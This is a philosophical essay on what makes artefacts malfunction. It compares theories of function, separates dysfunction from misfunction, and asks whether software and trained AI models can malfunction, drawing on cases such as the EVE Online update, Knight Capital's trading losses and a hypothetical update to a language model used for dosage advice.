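The causal-role condition requires evidence, which rules out the matchstick spacecraft. The evolutionary condition rules out purely private uses, so a pebble does not acquire the function of a paperweight if its owner tells no one about the idea. Toyoshima and Jansen's broader definition of malfunction has no such requirement.

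An object can belong to several use plans. For Houkes and Vermaas, the same aspirin tablet is a painkiller in a plan that calls for an occasional high dose and a blood thinner in one that calls for a low daily dose. Some plans are privileged because society recognises them, typically as the work of acknowledged designers, and following such a plan is proper use. A screwdriver is therefore not a paint-can opener, though people sometimes open cans with one. But social recognition does not always single out one plan. The proper use of the river Rhine is industrial cooling in some places and swimming in others, and a mobile phone may belong to so many plans that it is many things at once.

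### Malfunction as a disappointed expectation

The ICE theory allows people to ascribe a function to a thing on the basis of justified beliefs, even if those beliefs are false, and this makes malfunction possible. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from his phone. De Ridder still has every reason to believe that the phone will let him talk to his mother, so he is justified in ascribing that function to it. When he calls her and she can't hear him, the phone fails to do what he justifiably expected.

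Once he discovers the joke, though, he no longer believes that the phone can carry his voice. The intentional condition then fails, so he would have to say that the phone lost its function just when he learned what was wrong with it. De Ridder therefore amends the condition so that the person may believe the object *has or should have* the capacity. If the object has worn out, the person only needs to know that it used to have the capacity.

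The amendment may look circular, because it uses "should", the word that needed explaining. De Ridder grounds it in people's trust in competent designers. If his car won't start, he can claim that it should, because he has good reason to think that competent engineers designed it to provide transport. A year of trouble-free driving supports the claim, but he would be entitled to make it without that experience. Suppose the sound of the car has also reliably lulled a child to sleep, and one day the child stays awake. He might say that the car ought to have worked, but this claim is weaker because it rests only on past experience. The law also gives users rights against designers. This is a good answer to the worry that expectations are too weak to set a standard, because designers have made a commitment to users, whereas physicists expect a dropped stone to fall without anyone having promised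 that it will.

On this view, bad design can cause malfunction. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by noting that acknowledged designers make mistakes, so proper use is not always effective. The ballpoint pens that hardly write would then be malfunctioning, as Baker would say, since their buyers had good reason to expect them to write.

The ICE theory's results are harder to accept when the evidence shows that a product could never work. The homeopathic remedy Oscillococcinum contains one part duck liver and heart to 10^400 parts water. Artiga argues that scientists who call it ineffective take for granted that its function is to treat illness and object that it can't. On the ICE theory, those scientists could hardly justify ascribing that function to it, because they have no good reason to believe that it can or should have that effect. Houkes and Vermaas require support for ascribing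 a function in order to exclude far-fetched ones, whereas Artiga accepts functions that nothing could perform, and the dispute over amulets is the same. Buyers have a grievance on either view, but on the ICE theory it is against whoever misled them about what the remedy is for.

Badly broken objects are also a problem. Houkes and Vermaas suggest that there is still enough support for ascribing a function to such an object if someone could repair it. Artiga replies that inventing a new repair technique would then give a wrecked phone its function back. He adds that repair seems to assume there is already a function to restore.

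The ICE theory covers only when a person may ascribe a function to a thing, not what function the thing really has. Two people with different evidence may be justified in ascribing different functions to the same thing.

### Two later proposals

Artiga's dual-aspect theory is about the functions themselves. It combines copying with intention. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if and only if:

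- people have reproduced things of its type partly because those things did F;
- someone with control over the artefact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

An artefact that meets only one of these conditions has a marginal function. Driving nails is a paradigm function of a hammer. An amulet's protection against the evil eye is a marginal function because it rests on intention alone, and a totem pole's effect on group identity is marginal because it rests on copying alone. A rock that happens to block the wind has no function. The theory covers functions that nobody intended, as well as prototypes and devices that could never work, which are hard to explain on a purely historical account. Artiga uses a single notion of function with paradigm and marginal cases, whereas Preston used two separate notions for artefacts.

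The control requirement prevents idle thoughts from creating functions. Someone at home cannot turn the Eiffel Tower into a giant bird's nest by deciding that it is one. But the requirement is easy to meet. On Artiga's view, if you deliberately leave wild plants uncut in your garden, knowing that your neighbour is allergic to them, you give the plants the function of annoying the neighbour. By the same reasoning, a telephone that someone uses to prop a door open has the marginal function of holding it open, and it malfunctions if the door swings shut. Floridi and colleagues deny that this is a malfunction, and most people would surely agree with them.

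Hurshman (2023), in *Artifacts and intervention*, proposes a persistence theory, on which an artefact's function consists of whichever of its effects help its kind persist. Since the theory concerns what sustains the kind at present, we don't need to decide how much of its past counts as recent. A broken copy can keep its function as long as it still belongs to the kind. Hurshman argues that claims about function should help people decide how to use a technology and how to intervene when it has unwanted effects.

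Suppose a phone game's alerts keep children awake, and such games stay on the market because the alerts bring in advertising money. On the persistence theory, drawing players back is part of what the game is for, whatever its maker says in public. Parents who treat the alerts as a fault and ask for a repair have misunderstood the problem, and would do better to change the conditions that make the alerts profitable.

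This corrects a weakness of theories based on designers' stated purposes, which can hide what keeps a product in business. But it has the awkward consequence that the game is malfunctioning if its alerts stop one night, even though the children sleep better. Hurshman accepts that other notions of function may be needed for other purposes, and this seems right. Someone who asks whether a phone is broken usually wants to know whether it can make calls, not whether it still earns money for its maker.

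### The accounts compared

All seven accounts allow one thing to have several functions, but for different reasons.

| Account | What fixes the function | Who can change it | Can one thing have several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etiological | Effects that explain why people or nature kept reproducing things of its kind | Makers and buyers together, by changing what gets copied | Yes, if several effects helped |
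| Causal-role | What it can now contribute to a task of a larger system | Anyone who alters the part or the system, or analyses a different task | Yes, relative to different tasks |
| Organisational | What other parts need from it for the system to maintain itself | In an organism, nobody by simply deciding; it changes with the body's organisation | Yes, if other parts depend on it in several ways |
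| Designer's intention | What the designer meant it to do | The designer, or later makers if their intentions count | Yes, if the designer intended several |
| ICE | A shared use plan and justified beliefs about the thing's part in it | Anyone who devises a plan, has evidence that it works and passes it on | Yes, relative to different plans |
| Dual-aspect | Effects that led people to copy it, purposes of those who control it, or both | Designers, makers and users with control, and those who copy it | Yes, some central and some marginal |
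| Persistence | Effects that help its kind to persist now | Anyone who changes the conditions that keep the kind in existence | Yes, if several effects sustain the kind |

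## Can something be faulty for one function while it works for another?

A thing with several functions can fail at one and still perform another. For example, an apostle spoon that has lost the figure on its handle no longer depicts an apostle, but it still works as a spoon. The harder questions are which unwanted effects count as failures, and when failing at one function makes the whole thing faulty.

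### Reasons not to use a thing

Maarten Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), defines malfunction in terms of people's reasons for using or not using a thing. Suppose K is a kind of artefact, such as a drill, and K-ing is what people do with it, such as drilling. For Franssen, calling x a malfunctioning K means that x has certain features and that, because of them, anyone who wants the result of K-ing has a reason not to use x for K-ing.

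A malfunction gives someone a reason not to use an item for the function it can no longer perform properly, but that reason doesn't extend to other uses. In Franssen's example, the owner of a burnt-out iron has a reason not to iron shirts with it, but no reason not to use it as a paperweight. It even makes a better paperweight than a working iron, because nobody will need to take it off the papers to iron. The reason may also not be decisive. A bank robber has a reason not to use a jammed gun, but may still manage well enough by threatening people with it.

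Franssen assumes for simplicity that each artefact has one proper function. The definition still works without that assumption, because one object can belong to several kinds. A smartphone with a broken microphone is a malfunctioning telephone but a working camera, because anyone who wants to call a friend has a reason not to use it, while anyone who wants to take a photograph does not.

An object can be a malfunctioning member of a kind only if it belongs to that kind. Otherwise, as Franssen says, a sugar cube would be a malfunctioning aeroplane, since it can't fly anyone from Amsterdam to Dublin. For the same reason, the burnt-out iron, used to hold down papers, would not be a malfunctioning paperweight if the papers blew away.

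Some of Franssen's verdicts depend on who the user is. He says that a computer with a virus is malfunctioning for someone who can only run the software that came with it, but is as reliable as ever for someone who knows how to remove the virus. This seems to go too far, because a fault remains until someone fixes it, just as a flat tyre is still flat when the driver is a mechanic who can change it in minutes.

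A bigger difficulty is that people can have a reason not to use a thing that works well. Floridi and colleagues point out that a car's exhaust fumes are a reason not to drive it, yet people don't call a car faulty just because it pollutes. Requiring the reason to be decisive doesn't help, because a car with a horrible squeal has something wrong with it even if its owner sensibly goes on driving it.

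### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunction into two kinds. A token *dysfunctions* if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable. It usually starts the car, but it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it moves every time but leaves streaks.

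A thing *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also does something unwanted. Floridi and colleagues define this separately for tokens and types. A token misfunctions if and only if:

- using it produces side effects of a certain sort;
- those side effects give people a reason not to use it;
- normal tokens of the same type do not produce them.

A type misfunctions if and only if:

- using its tokens typically produces side effects of a certain sort;
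- those side effects give people a reason not to use its tokens;
- there are, in principle, comparable types with the same function that do not produce them.

One of their examples comes from a recall notice for certain Olympus film cameras, which could overheat because of a defect in the flash circuit. Such a camera takes good pictures but may burn the person holding it. The misfunction belongs to the token if one camera overheats while others of the same model stay cool, and to the type if every camera of the model overheats.

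Another recall concerned a gas cooker that cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor. The fault was in the design, which lacked an adequate heat shield under the oven, rather than in a broken part.

When only one token misfunctions, it usually has a broken part. A water heater that gives off carbon monoxide may still heat water as well as ever, but a seal that should have kept the gas in has probably failed. The heater misfunctions because the seal dysfunctions, and a repairer can replace the seal. When every cooker of a model misfunctions, repairing one to match the others would achieve nothing, so the manufacturer has to recall them all.

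Floridi and colleagues deny that copies of a program can malfunction in either way, but their distinction still helps describe what goes wrong with AI systems. A dosage adviser that gives the wrong dose one time in ten is unreliable, while a translation service that translates every letter accurately but also shows each customer someone else's letter has an unwanted side effect.

### Could the maker have avoided it?

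The scorched floor and the exhaust fumes are both unwanted, and nobody designed either product to cause them. Floridi and colleagues think the difference that matters is whether the effect is avoidable. An oven can cook without damaging the floor, and a car can run without squealing, but a petrol engine cannot run without producing fumes. Most ovens also leave the floor undamaged while all petrol cars pollute, but they think this difference in frequency is only close to the one that matters.

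An effect counts as avoidable only if people can get an alternative that is about as useful without extraordinary effort. For cars, this includes having somewhere to refuel. In 2014, Floridi and colleagues thought people would probably keep accepting fumes as unavoidable until cleaner vehicles had the infrastructure they needed. They thought pollution might later count as misfunction.

It follows that a thing can become faulty without changing. A petrol car might work properly for twenty years and then begin to misfunction because someone has built charging stations nearby. It is strange to say this about an existing car, but reasonable to say it about the design, because manufacturers who still sold it would be ignoring an alternative that did not exist when they drew it up. It seems better to judge an old car by what was possible when it was made, and to hold new designs to a higher standard.

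Trade-offs raise another problem. Suppose one type of heater is noisy and a rival type is smelly. Each is evidence that the other's defect is avoidable, so both types seem to misfunction, even if nobody knows how to build a heater that is both quiet and odourless. Floridi and colleagues consider a case with this structure and propose comparing both types with a design that has neither effect. But a specification can describe such a heater even if nobody can build it. For the defects to count as avoidable, a heater with neither must be available without extraordinary effort.

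### Function or constraint?

Someone might object that a camera's full function is to take pictures without burning anyone. An overheating camera would then fail at its function, and misfunction would just be dysfunction with the function described more fully.

Floridi and colleagues reply that the description would never be full enough, because one could always add another harmful effect. A camera also shouldn't interfere with other appliances, make distracting noises, smoke or smell. They count only the good effect of using a thing as its function. The requirement that the camera not burn anyone is a *constraint* on how it performs that function.

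An objector could replace the list with a general phrase such as "without undue harm". Floridi and colleagues would find that too vague, and keeping function and constraint separate is also more useful in practice. If a shop assistant says only that a camera doesn't do what it should, the customer doesn't know whether it takes bad pictures or could hurt her hands.

A constraint on one product may be the function of another. Not burning people is a constraint on a camera, but preventing burns is what an oven glove is for. Similarly, keeping one customer's letters private from another is a constraint on an AI translation service, while giving a safe dose is the function of an AI dosage adviser. An adviser that recommends ten times the correct amount is failing at its main job, although the danger to the patient may make this look like a safety problem separate from the quality of its answers.

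### Faulty for what, as what and when

Floridi and colleagues say that their definition of dysfunction is relative to a chosen function and type, because one token can belong to several types and each type can have several functions. Baker and Jansen both add the conditions of use. Put together, this gives a complete charge of malfunction the following form:

*x is faulty for function f, as a token of type T, in conditions c.*

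The function f must be one of the thing's proper functions. Otherwise, a telephone would count as faulty just because it can't hold a door open. If a thing has several proper functions, we have to judge it separately for each one. A smartphone with a broken microphone is faulty for making calls but not for taking photographs. These judgments are consistent, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

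The type T sets the standard of comparison, and it need not be the particular model. Floridi and colleagues allow that if no copy of a camera model could take a picture, the model might still dysfunction compared with cameras in general. This removes much of the disagreement about ballpoint pens that hardly write, because each is a normal token of a bad design but a poor token of the type *pen*. A dosage adviser, too, is more usefully compared with a wider type, such as other dosage advisers.

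A good example of a broad type may be a bad example of a narrower one, or the reverse. Franssen observes in *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013) that a good knife can be too sharp for slitting open the pages of an uncut book, and that a fairly poor violin may be a good one to play outdoors in the rain. A cheap or worn saw is best for cutting gypsum blocks, because the blocks ruin an expensive one. Similarly, a language model that is good by the general standard for language models may be bad at calculating doses.

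The conditions c exclude failures caused by a thing's surroundings, as in Franssen's example of a torch with flat batteries. Stating the conditions can also help when people disagree about whether a thing works. *Ontological analysis of malfunctions* (Compagno and Borgo, 2024) repeats Del Frate's engineering example of a chemical barrel, carried on a trailer, that has a small crack near the top. The barrel no longer meets its specification, but it may still carry its load. It would presumably leak if the trailer tipped over, so it is sound on level roads but faulty in an accident, and the specification has to cover both.

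Malfunction is still a matter of fact. People can disagree about which function matters to them, but whether a phone with a broken microphone can carry a voice depends on the phone's condition.

The grammar of "malfunctioning" supports treating malfunction as relative to a particular function. In *A new logic of technical malfunction*, Jespersen and Carrara argue that the word modifies another property, such as being a corkscrew, rather than naming a property that a thing has on its own, as "red" does. A red car that is also a taxi is a red taxi. But a skilful surgeon who plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist, and a malfunctioning telephone that is also a camera need not be a malfunctioning camera.

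### When the whole thing is faulty

People seldom state the function, type and conditions when they say a phone is broken, and usually everyone knows what they mean. But because a phone has several functions, two people can agree on everything it can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is broken.

One might try to settle this by asking whether a malfunctioning thing is still the kind of thing it was. A malfunctioning engine is still an engine on the subsective reading but not on the privative reading. *Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction* (Jespersen and Carrara, 2011) explains that both readings imply that it lacks the disposition to function as an engine.

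Toyoshima and Jansen apply this to a smartphone that can't make calls. They argue that whether it is still a smartphone depends at least partly on the definition of "smartphone", in particular on whether smartphones are a subtype of telephone. If they are, then on the privative reading the device is no longer a telephone and therefore no longer a smartphone, although it may still be a camera and a small computer. If smartphones are basically pocket computers, it is still a smartphone on either reading.

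The subsective reading fits ordinary speech better. Franssen once owned a pair of nail scissors so bad that they were almost useless, and he thinks few people would deny that they were nail scissors. On his account, a thing can malfunction as a K only if it is still a K by design. This has limits, since, as De Ridder remarks, it would be hard to keep calling something a television after someone had smashed it to pieces.

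The choice of reading affects only what we call the thing. An owner can know that her phone is still a smartphone without knowing whether to replace it.

Engineers call the cases in between partial failures. Electropedia's *partial failure* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure in which an item loses some but not all of its required functions. In a *complete failure*, it loses all of them. A smartphone with a broken torch has failed partially, but so has one that can't make calls, and most owners would put up with the broken torch. Electropedia also allows engineers to grade failures by the severity of their consequences, from insignificant to catastrophic, and leaves the choice of criteria to each field.

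Sometimes a whole product is judged faulty because it fails at one function, even if it fails only in rare conditions. In Australia, a mobile phone whose own network is down should switch to another network to call Triple Zero, the emergency number. Telstra's *Keeping you safe* (2025) explains that the phone company's tests in 2025 found that some older Samsung phones did not connect properly to the Vodafone network when the other networks were unavailable. The phones otherwise worked. According to Optus' *Customer update Triple Zero and Samsung devices* (2025), the problem mattered only on the rare occasions when both the Optus and Telstra networks were down.

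iTnews' *Telstra finds firmware locked Samsung handsets to Vodafone for Triple-0 calls* reported Telstra's explanation. The phones' built-in software relied on Vodafone's older 3G network for emergency calls. The fault therefore lay in the affected models and not in a few damaged handsets. Under rules that the communications regulator, ACMA, introduced in 2024, telephone companies must identify phones that cannot reach the emergency service, and then notify and help their owners. Telstra told customers that they had 28 days to update or replace an affected phone before it lost access to every Australian mobile network.

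Blocking thus left a phone that could call Triple Zero almost all the time unable to call it at all. The policy makes sense if most owners then get a phone that works, since someone in an emergency can't wait for a network to recover. A blocked phone can still take photographs and use Wi-Fi for data. The rules make emergency calls an essential function of anything that connects to a mobile network, but a phone's failure to make those calls doesn't mean its camera is faulty.

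For ordinary goods, the test in British law comes closer to covering every function. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lists fitness for all the purposes for which people usually supply such goods among the aspects of quality that may be relevant, so a buyer may have a complaint about one failed purpose even if the others are fine. But the goods only have to meet the standard a reasonable person would find satisfactory in the circumstances. The official notes to the Act say this standard may be lower for cheap or disposable goods, which would include the cheap dart gun.

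### One update, three products

A language model that powers a translation service, a coding assistant and a dosage adviser is a harder case, because one change can make it better at some functions and worse at others. Suppose its developer updates it and tests its answers before and after the update. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| Function | Share of use | Correct before | Correct after | Required |
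|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 60% | 92% | 97% | 85% |
| Coding | 30% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Dosage advice | 10% | 95% | 75% | 90% |

A real hospital would demand far more than 90 per cent, but the lower figure makes the numbers easier to follow. The developer wants to know whether the update is an improvement, and the three firms want to know whether the new version is faulty.

The simplest method is to average the scores, weighted by how much people use each function. Before the update, the average is 0.6 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 95 = 88.7. Afterwards, it is 0.6 × 97 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 75 = 92.7, so the update is a clear success by this measure.

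The average correctly reflects a fall in the total number of mistakes. Out of 1,000 typical requests, the old version gets 113 wrong and the new one 73. But wrong doses rise from 5 to 25, and in the average a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong translation. Suppose a wrong dose is *w* times as bad as any other mistake. The old version then does 108 + 5*w* units of harm and the new one 48 + 25*w*. These are equal when *w* is 3, so the update increases total harm if a wrong dose is more than three times as bad as a wrong translation or a broken program.

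Weighting by use is also only one option. If all three functions count equally, the average falls from 89.0 to 87.3, and nothing about the model determines which weights are right. Whichever weights the developer chooses, the better translations help people writing letters, not the patients harmed by the wrong doses.

A stricter method is to judge the model by its weakest function. The minimum falls from 80 to 75, so the update looks like a failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the average and the minimum as two cases of one formula. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with equal weights, the generalised mean is

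M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, in which high scores make up for low ones. Lower values of *p* give more weight to low scores. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

Fourati wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58 per cent across ten abilities, although it scored zero at storing long-term memories. He argues that no amount of skill elsewhere should hide such a gap. His own measure, which averages the formula's results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, gives GPT-5 24 per cent.

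A somewhat stricter mean would not help the dosage firm, though. With the three scores still weighted by use, their harmonic mean also rises, from 88.3 to 92.1. A score near zero would lower the harmonic mean sharply, but 75 is not near zero. It is too low only because of what people use the answers for.

The minimum has the same weakness. Fourati notes that it changes only when the weakest score does. Before the update, the weakest score was 80 for coding, which was good enough for coding. If dosage advice had then dropped from 95 to 80 and nothing else had changed, the minimum would have stayed at 80, even though the adviser had become unsafe.

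It is better to compare each score with the level required for that function. The old version meets all three requirements, and the new one fails for dosage. The model as a whole could then count as faulty if it falls short at any function, or only if it falls short at an essential one. If dosage advice is essential, the new version is faulty under both rules. The rules would give different results if coding had fallen to 70 instead and nobody regarded coding as essential.

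| Way of judging the whole | Before | After | Conclusion about the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by use | 88.7 | 92.7 | Better |
| Average, equal weights | 89.0 | 87.3 | Worse |
| Harmonic mean, weighted by use | 88.3 | 92.1 | Better |
| Minimum | 80 | 75 | Worse |
| Every function meets its requirement | Yes | No | Faulty |
| Dosage advice is essential and meets its requirement | Yes | No | Faulty |

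An average can help a developer decide which version is more useful overall, but it doesn't show whether a version is fit for a particular job, because exceeding the requirements of one job doesn't make up for falling short in another. The dosage adviser's only function is to give doses, so the updated adviser is faulty however good the translations are. The translation firm has no reason to call its own product faulty, since nobody asks it for doses.

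The developer may not have been able to avoid the loss in a single version. The old version is evidence that 95 per cent is achievable for dosage, but, as with the noisy heater and the smelly one, it isn't evidence that anyone can combine that with 97 per cent for translation. The developer may not need to combine them, because it could give the new version to the translation and coding firms and leave the dosage adviser on the old one. But if it announced only that the average had risen by four points, the dosage firm would have no reason to ask to keep the old version.

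## Can software or a trained model malfunction at all?

A new copy of a faulty dosage adviser would give the same wrong doses as the original. Floridi and colleagues think this makes software fundamentally different from other artefacts. They argue that a copy of a program can neither dysfunction nor misfunction, and that what people call a software malfunction is a design error or a hardware fault.

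### Identical copies

A programmer writes source code, a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can carry out, and the publisher distributes copies of the result. For Floridi and colleagues, each copy, such as the Skype file on one laptop, is a token. A factory can turn out one bad starter motor among thousands of good ones, but every copy of a program inherits the merits and defects of a single design. They draw three conclusions:

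- A copy of a program cannot dysfunction because, leaving the hardware aside, it cannot be less reliable or effective than other copies of its type.
- A copy cannot misfunction because there are no normal copies without the side effect.
- A type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with another type, actual or possible, that does the same job without the side effect.

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers but accidentally types a plus sign. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues say that, strictly, we should judge a copy by the function its code actually computes, which is addition. By that standard, the copy works and the programmer made the mistake.

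This changes the standard to suit the product. We still judge a pen that hardly writes by how well it writes. Floridi and colleagues allow that a useless camera model can dysfunction compared with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the program is a dysfunctional token of the broader type *multiplication program*. They resist this conclusion on the grounds that failures of software types always result from design errors. But a design error also caused the scorched kitchen floors, and they counted that cooker as misfunctioning.

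For side effects, they do compare one type of software with another. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. OpenOffice Writer, a rival program, does the same job without restarting, so this version of Word misfunctions as a type. Even if Word were the only word processor, one could compare it with a possible version that didn't restart. Such comparisons are less fanciful for software than for heaters, since publishers often release the corrected version a few days later.

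The claim that all copies are alike also has exceptions. Floridi and colleagues mention a scratched CD-ROM on which one instruction has become corrupted, and they are inclined to blame the hardware. But if someone copies the corrupted file to a new disk in a new computer, the fault remains even though the hardware is sound, and other copies of the program still work. The corrupted copy then looks like an ordinary defective token. Anyone who replies that it is no longer a copy of the same program would also have to say that a starter motor with missing teeth is no longer a token of its type.

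### The EVE Online update

Floridi and colleagues illustrate their second conclusion with an update to the online game EVE Online that left some players' computers unable to start. Thorsteinsson (2007), who directed the software group at CCP, the company that makes the game, explained the cause in *About the boot.ini issue*. The game had a file called boot.ini, and Windows used a file of the same name to start up. The update was supposed to delete the game's old file and install a new one. CCP's programmers had told the installer which folder to work in and assumed that the delete command would apply there. But the command needed the file's full location, and without it the installer deleted the Windows file instead.

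Every copy of the update contained this mistake, so there were no normal copies to compare it with. Yet identical copies had different effects on different computers. A computer recovered by itself if Windows was on the first section of its start-up disk. Most of CCP's own computers seem to have been set up that way, which is partly why testing did not reveal the problem. Thorsteinsson installed the update on the evening of its release, restarted his computer and noticed nothing wrong. Floridi and colleagues write that several thousand computers were affected. CCP heard from fewer than 215 affected users, though others may not have got in touch.

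No hardware had broken, and whether a copy did harm depended on the machine it ran on. It is most natural to say that the update misfunctioned as a type. CCP withdrew it within six hours and soon released a corrected version, which overwrote the old files without deleting anything first. The corrected version is the kind of comparable type that Floridi and colleagues require.

### Can a computer compute wrongly?

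Dewhurst (2020) argues in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* that computers never miscompute, a stronger claim that covers hardware as well. In philosophy, a computer miscomputes if it performs a computation but performs it wrongly. Piccinini holds that any good account of physical computers must explain how this can happen. Dewhurst replies that if a designer, manufacturer, programmer or user makes a mistake, the machine still follows the rules it has, and if it catches fire or loses power, it has stopped computing rather than computed wrongly.

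A machine that changes physically but keeps running is a harder case. An AND gate, for example, is a small circuit that gives a high output only if both its inputs are high. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1 volt, and the gate gives a high output when their sum is above 1.5 volts. If wear lowers that threshold to 0.5 volts, a single high input is enough, and the gate now computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the gate is a malfunctioning component but denies that it miscomputes. On his view, a component's physical structure determines its rule, and the worn gate follows its new rule perfectly.

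If that is what a rule is, nothing could compute wrongly, however badly it served its owner. Accounts based on present abilities faced the same difficulty with the ruined lung. Tucker, another philosopher Dewhurst discusses, distinguishes a computer's proper function from its actual one and defines miscomputation as a mismatch between them. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so much of the dispute is about the word. He has a practical reason for avoiding the word, since a programming error and a worn circuit need different remedies. But a punctured tyre and a badly designed wheel also need different remedies, and both can be reasons for calling a car faulty.

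### Software that depends on other software

Those who argue that software cannot malfunction attribute every failure to either a design error or a hardware fault. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reject two assumptions behind this argument. One, which they call "complete control", is that software engineers fully determine how a machine behaves. The other, "self-containedness", is that a piece of software is a separate unit whose behaviour depends on nothing else. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and that many people and programs take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary even if the hardware is sound and nobody has made a design error.

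Their point about complexity is mainly about blame. If no technique could have found a fault, the engineers may not be to blame, but the fault may still be in the design. Their point about the many people and programs involved threatens the argument more directly. *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) describes a case from August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all its servers except one. The new version reused a switch that had once activated a routine the firm no longer wanted. When staff turned the switch on, the updated servers ran the new routine and the remaining server ran the old one, which issued millions of erroneous trades. The firm lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes.

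The trading system as a whole was not doing what Knight Capital had built it to do. Floridi and colleagues could say that the two versions were different types and that each copy followed its own design, but that is true only of the copies. Reusing the switch was arguably a design error, though it would have done no harm if staff had updated every server. The failure came from the combination of the old program, the new one and how staff installed them.

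Some errors fit neither category neatly. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes "soft errors", which come neither from bugs nor from lasting hardware defects. For example, an atomic nucleus in a chip may capture a neutron and throw off a particle that changes a value in memory. A defender of the argument can still say that the memory failed for an instant. In Jansen's terms, the memory was malfunctioning but did not have a malfunction, because nothing needed repair afterwards.

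Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, answer de Haas and Houkes. Primiero was one of the three philosophers who had argued that software cannot malfunction. The new paper accepts that complete control and self-containedness no longer hold. But it objects that de Haas and Houkes, in trying to lighten software engineers' responsibility, move it to other software engineers. In the EVE Online case, de Haas and Houkes would partly blame the engineers at Microsoft for letting an installer delete a file that Windows needed. Thorsteinsson wondered why Windows did not protect the file, but he refused to blame Microsoft for CCP's mistake.

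This objection concerns who is responsible and does not restore the claim that software cannot malfunction. *Publication* (2025), a summary on the website Understanding Software, reports de Haas and Houkes's own view of responsibility, which is that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have foreseen it. That seems right for Knight Capital, but less so for the program with the mistyped plus sign.

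### The parts of a learning system

The programmer who typed the plus sign meant to write a program that multiplies, and that intention provides a standard for the code. Nobody writes the rule by which a trained model tells a wolf from a dog. According to Buda and colleagues, a trained model lacks a functional specification of its own, because what it does emerges from running a training procedure on examples. They conclude that we should never assess a model in isolation, but as one of three connected parts:

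| Part | What it is | Errors that can arise there |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The examples used in training | Design errors |
| Training engine | The ordinary software that adjusts the model to fit the examples | Design errors |
| Learned model | The result | Errors of prediction and justification |

A design error may be an inconsistency or an omission. An engineer might choose a scoring formula that requires probabilities between 0 and 1, but let the model produce larger numbers. Or she might forget to set how many examples the engine processes at a time, so the software uses an unsuitable default. The examples in the sample may likewise contradict one another or leave out important cases.

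Malfunction is less clear when the engine works as intended and the examples are genuine. In January 2016 Google Translate began to translate the Ukrainian for "Russia" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It had learned this from how some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea. One pupil in Petricek's dialogue says that this was not an error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, which the first dismisses as a marketing slogan. A third suggests that it was a mistake only if Google had to change the algorithm, rather than just the examples, to fix it.

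As a classmate objects, the third pupil's test makes the verdict depend on a repair that had not yet happened. A simpler test is whether the service did what people can justifiably expect of it. A translation service should get the name of a country right, and "Mordor" is not what the Ukrainian word means. The learned model may have no written specification, but the service has a recognised function and failed to perform it. Buda and colleagues' categories help to locate the cause, which was probably a design error in the sample. In *An intentionalist understanding of software functions* (2026, listed on PhilPeople), de Haas also looks for the standard outside the code, in the effect that the designer intended the software to have.

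### Error without malfunction

A prediction error is a mismatch between a model's answer and the truth. Buda and colleagues give two reasons why such errors are inevitable. If *X* is the information the model receives and *Y* is the correct answer, then

*Y* = *F*(*X*) + *ε*.

*F* is the true pattern connecting the two, and *ε* is the influence of everything that *X* leaves out. Training causes some errors because it can only approximate *F* from limited examples. But even a model that had learned *F* exactly would sometimes be wrong because of *ε*. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error.

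Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need to return within a month. Half its patients have one kind of record, and 10 per cent of them return. The other half have another kind, and 70 per cent of them return. If the records show nothing else, the most accurate policy is to predict that nobody in the first group will return and everyone in the second will. This is wrong for 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, or 20 per cent of all patients. No model can do better with those records, so if a model is wrong 28 per cent of the time, only 8 percentage points of its error are avoidable.

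A model can therefore make mistakes and still work correctly, much as a missile in working order can miss. It dysfunctions if it is wrong more often than people can justifiably expect, and that expected error rate may be somewhat above the theoretical minimum. The minimum depends on the information the model receives. If a blood test would separate the patients better, the hospital could complain that the designers had left it out. Unavoidable error is a much weaker excuse for a dosage adviser, because the right dose often follows from the drug, the child's weight and a published table.

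Two models with the same overall error rate can also disagree about a particular patient. At least one of them must be wrong about her, but that alone does not make it faulty, because the other may be wrong about someone else.

Buda and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that all methods of learning to classify do equally well when averaged over every possible dataset. No method is therefore best for everything, but that does not excuse a model that does badly at its actual job. The average includes datasets with no pattern at all, whereas wolves and dogs do differ in appearance.

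Some prediction errors seem very strange to people. In a well-known experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an otherwise good image classifier confidently labelled it a gibbon. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples. Whether this kind of error counts as a malfunction depends on the conditions the classifier was built to handle. An app that sorts holiday photographs need not withstand deliberate tampering, but a system that checks faces at a locked door should, since intruders will try to fool it. Buda and colleagues add that ordinary textures, colours and lighting can also produce bizarre errors without any tampering.

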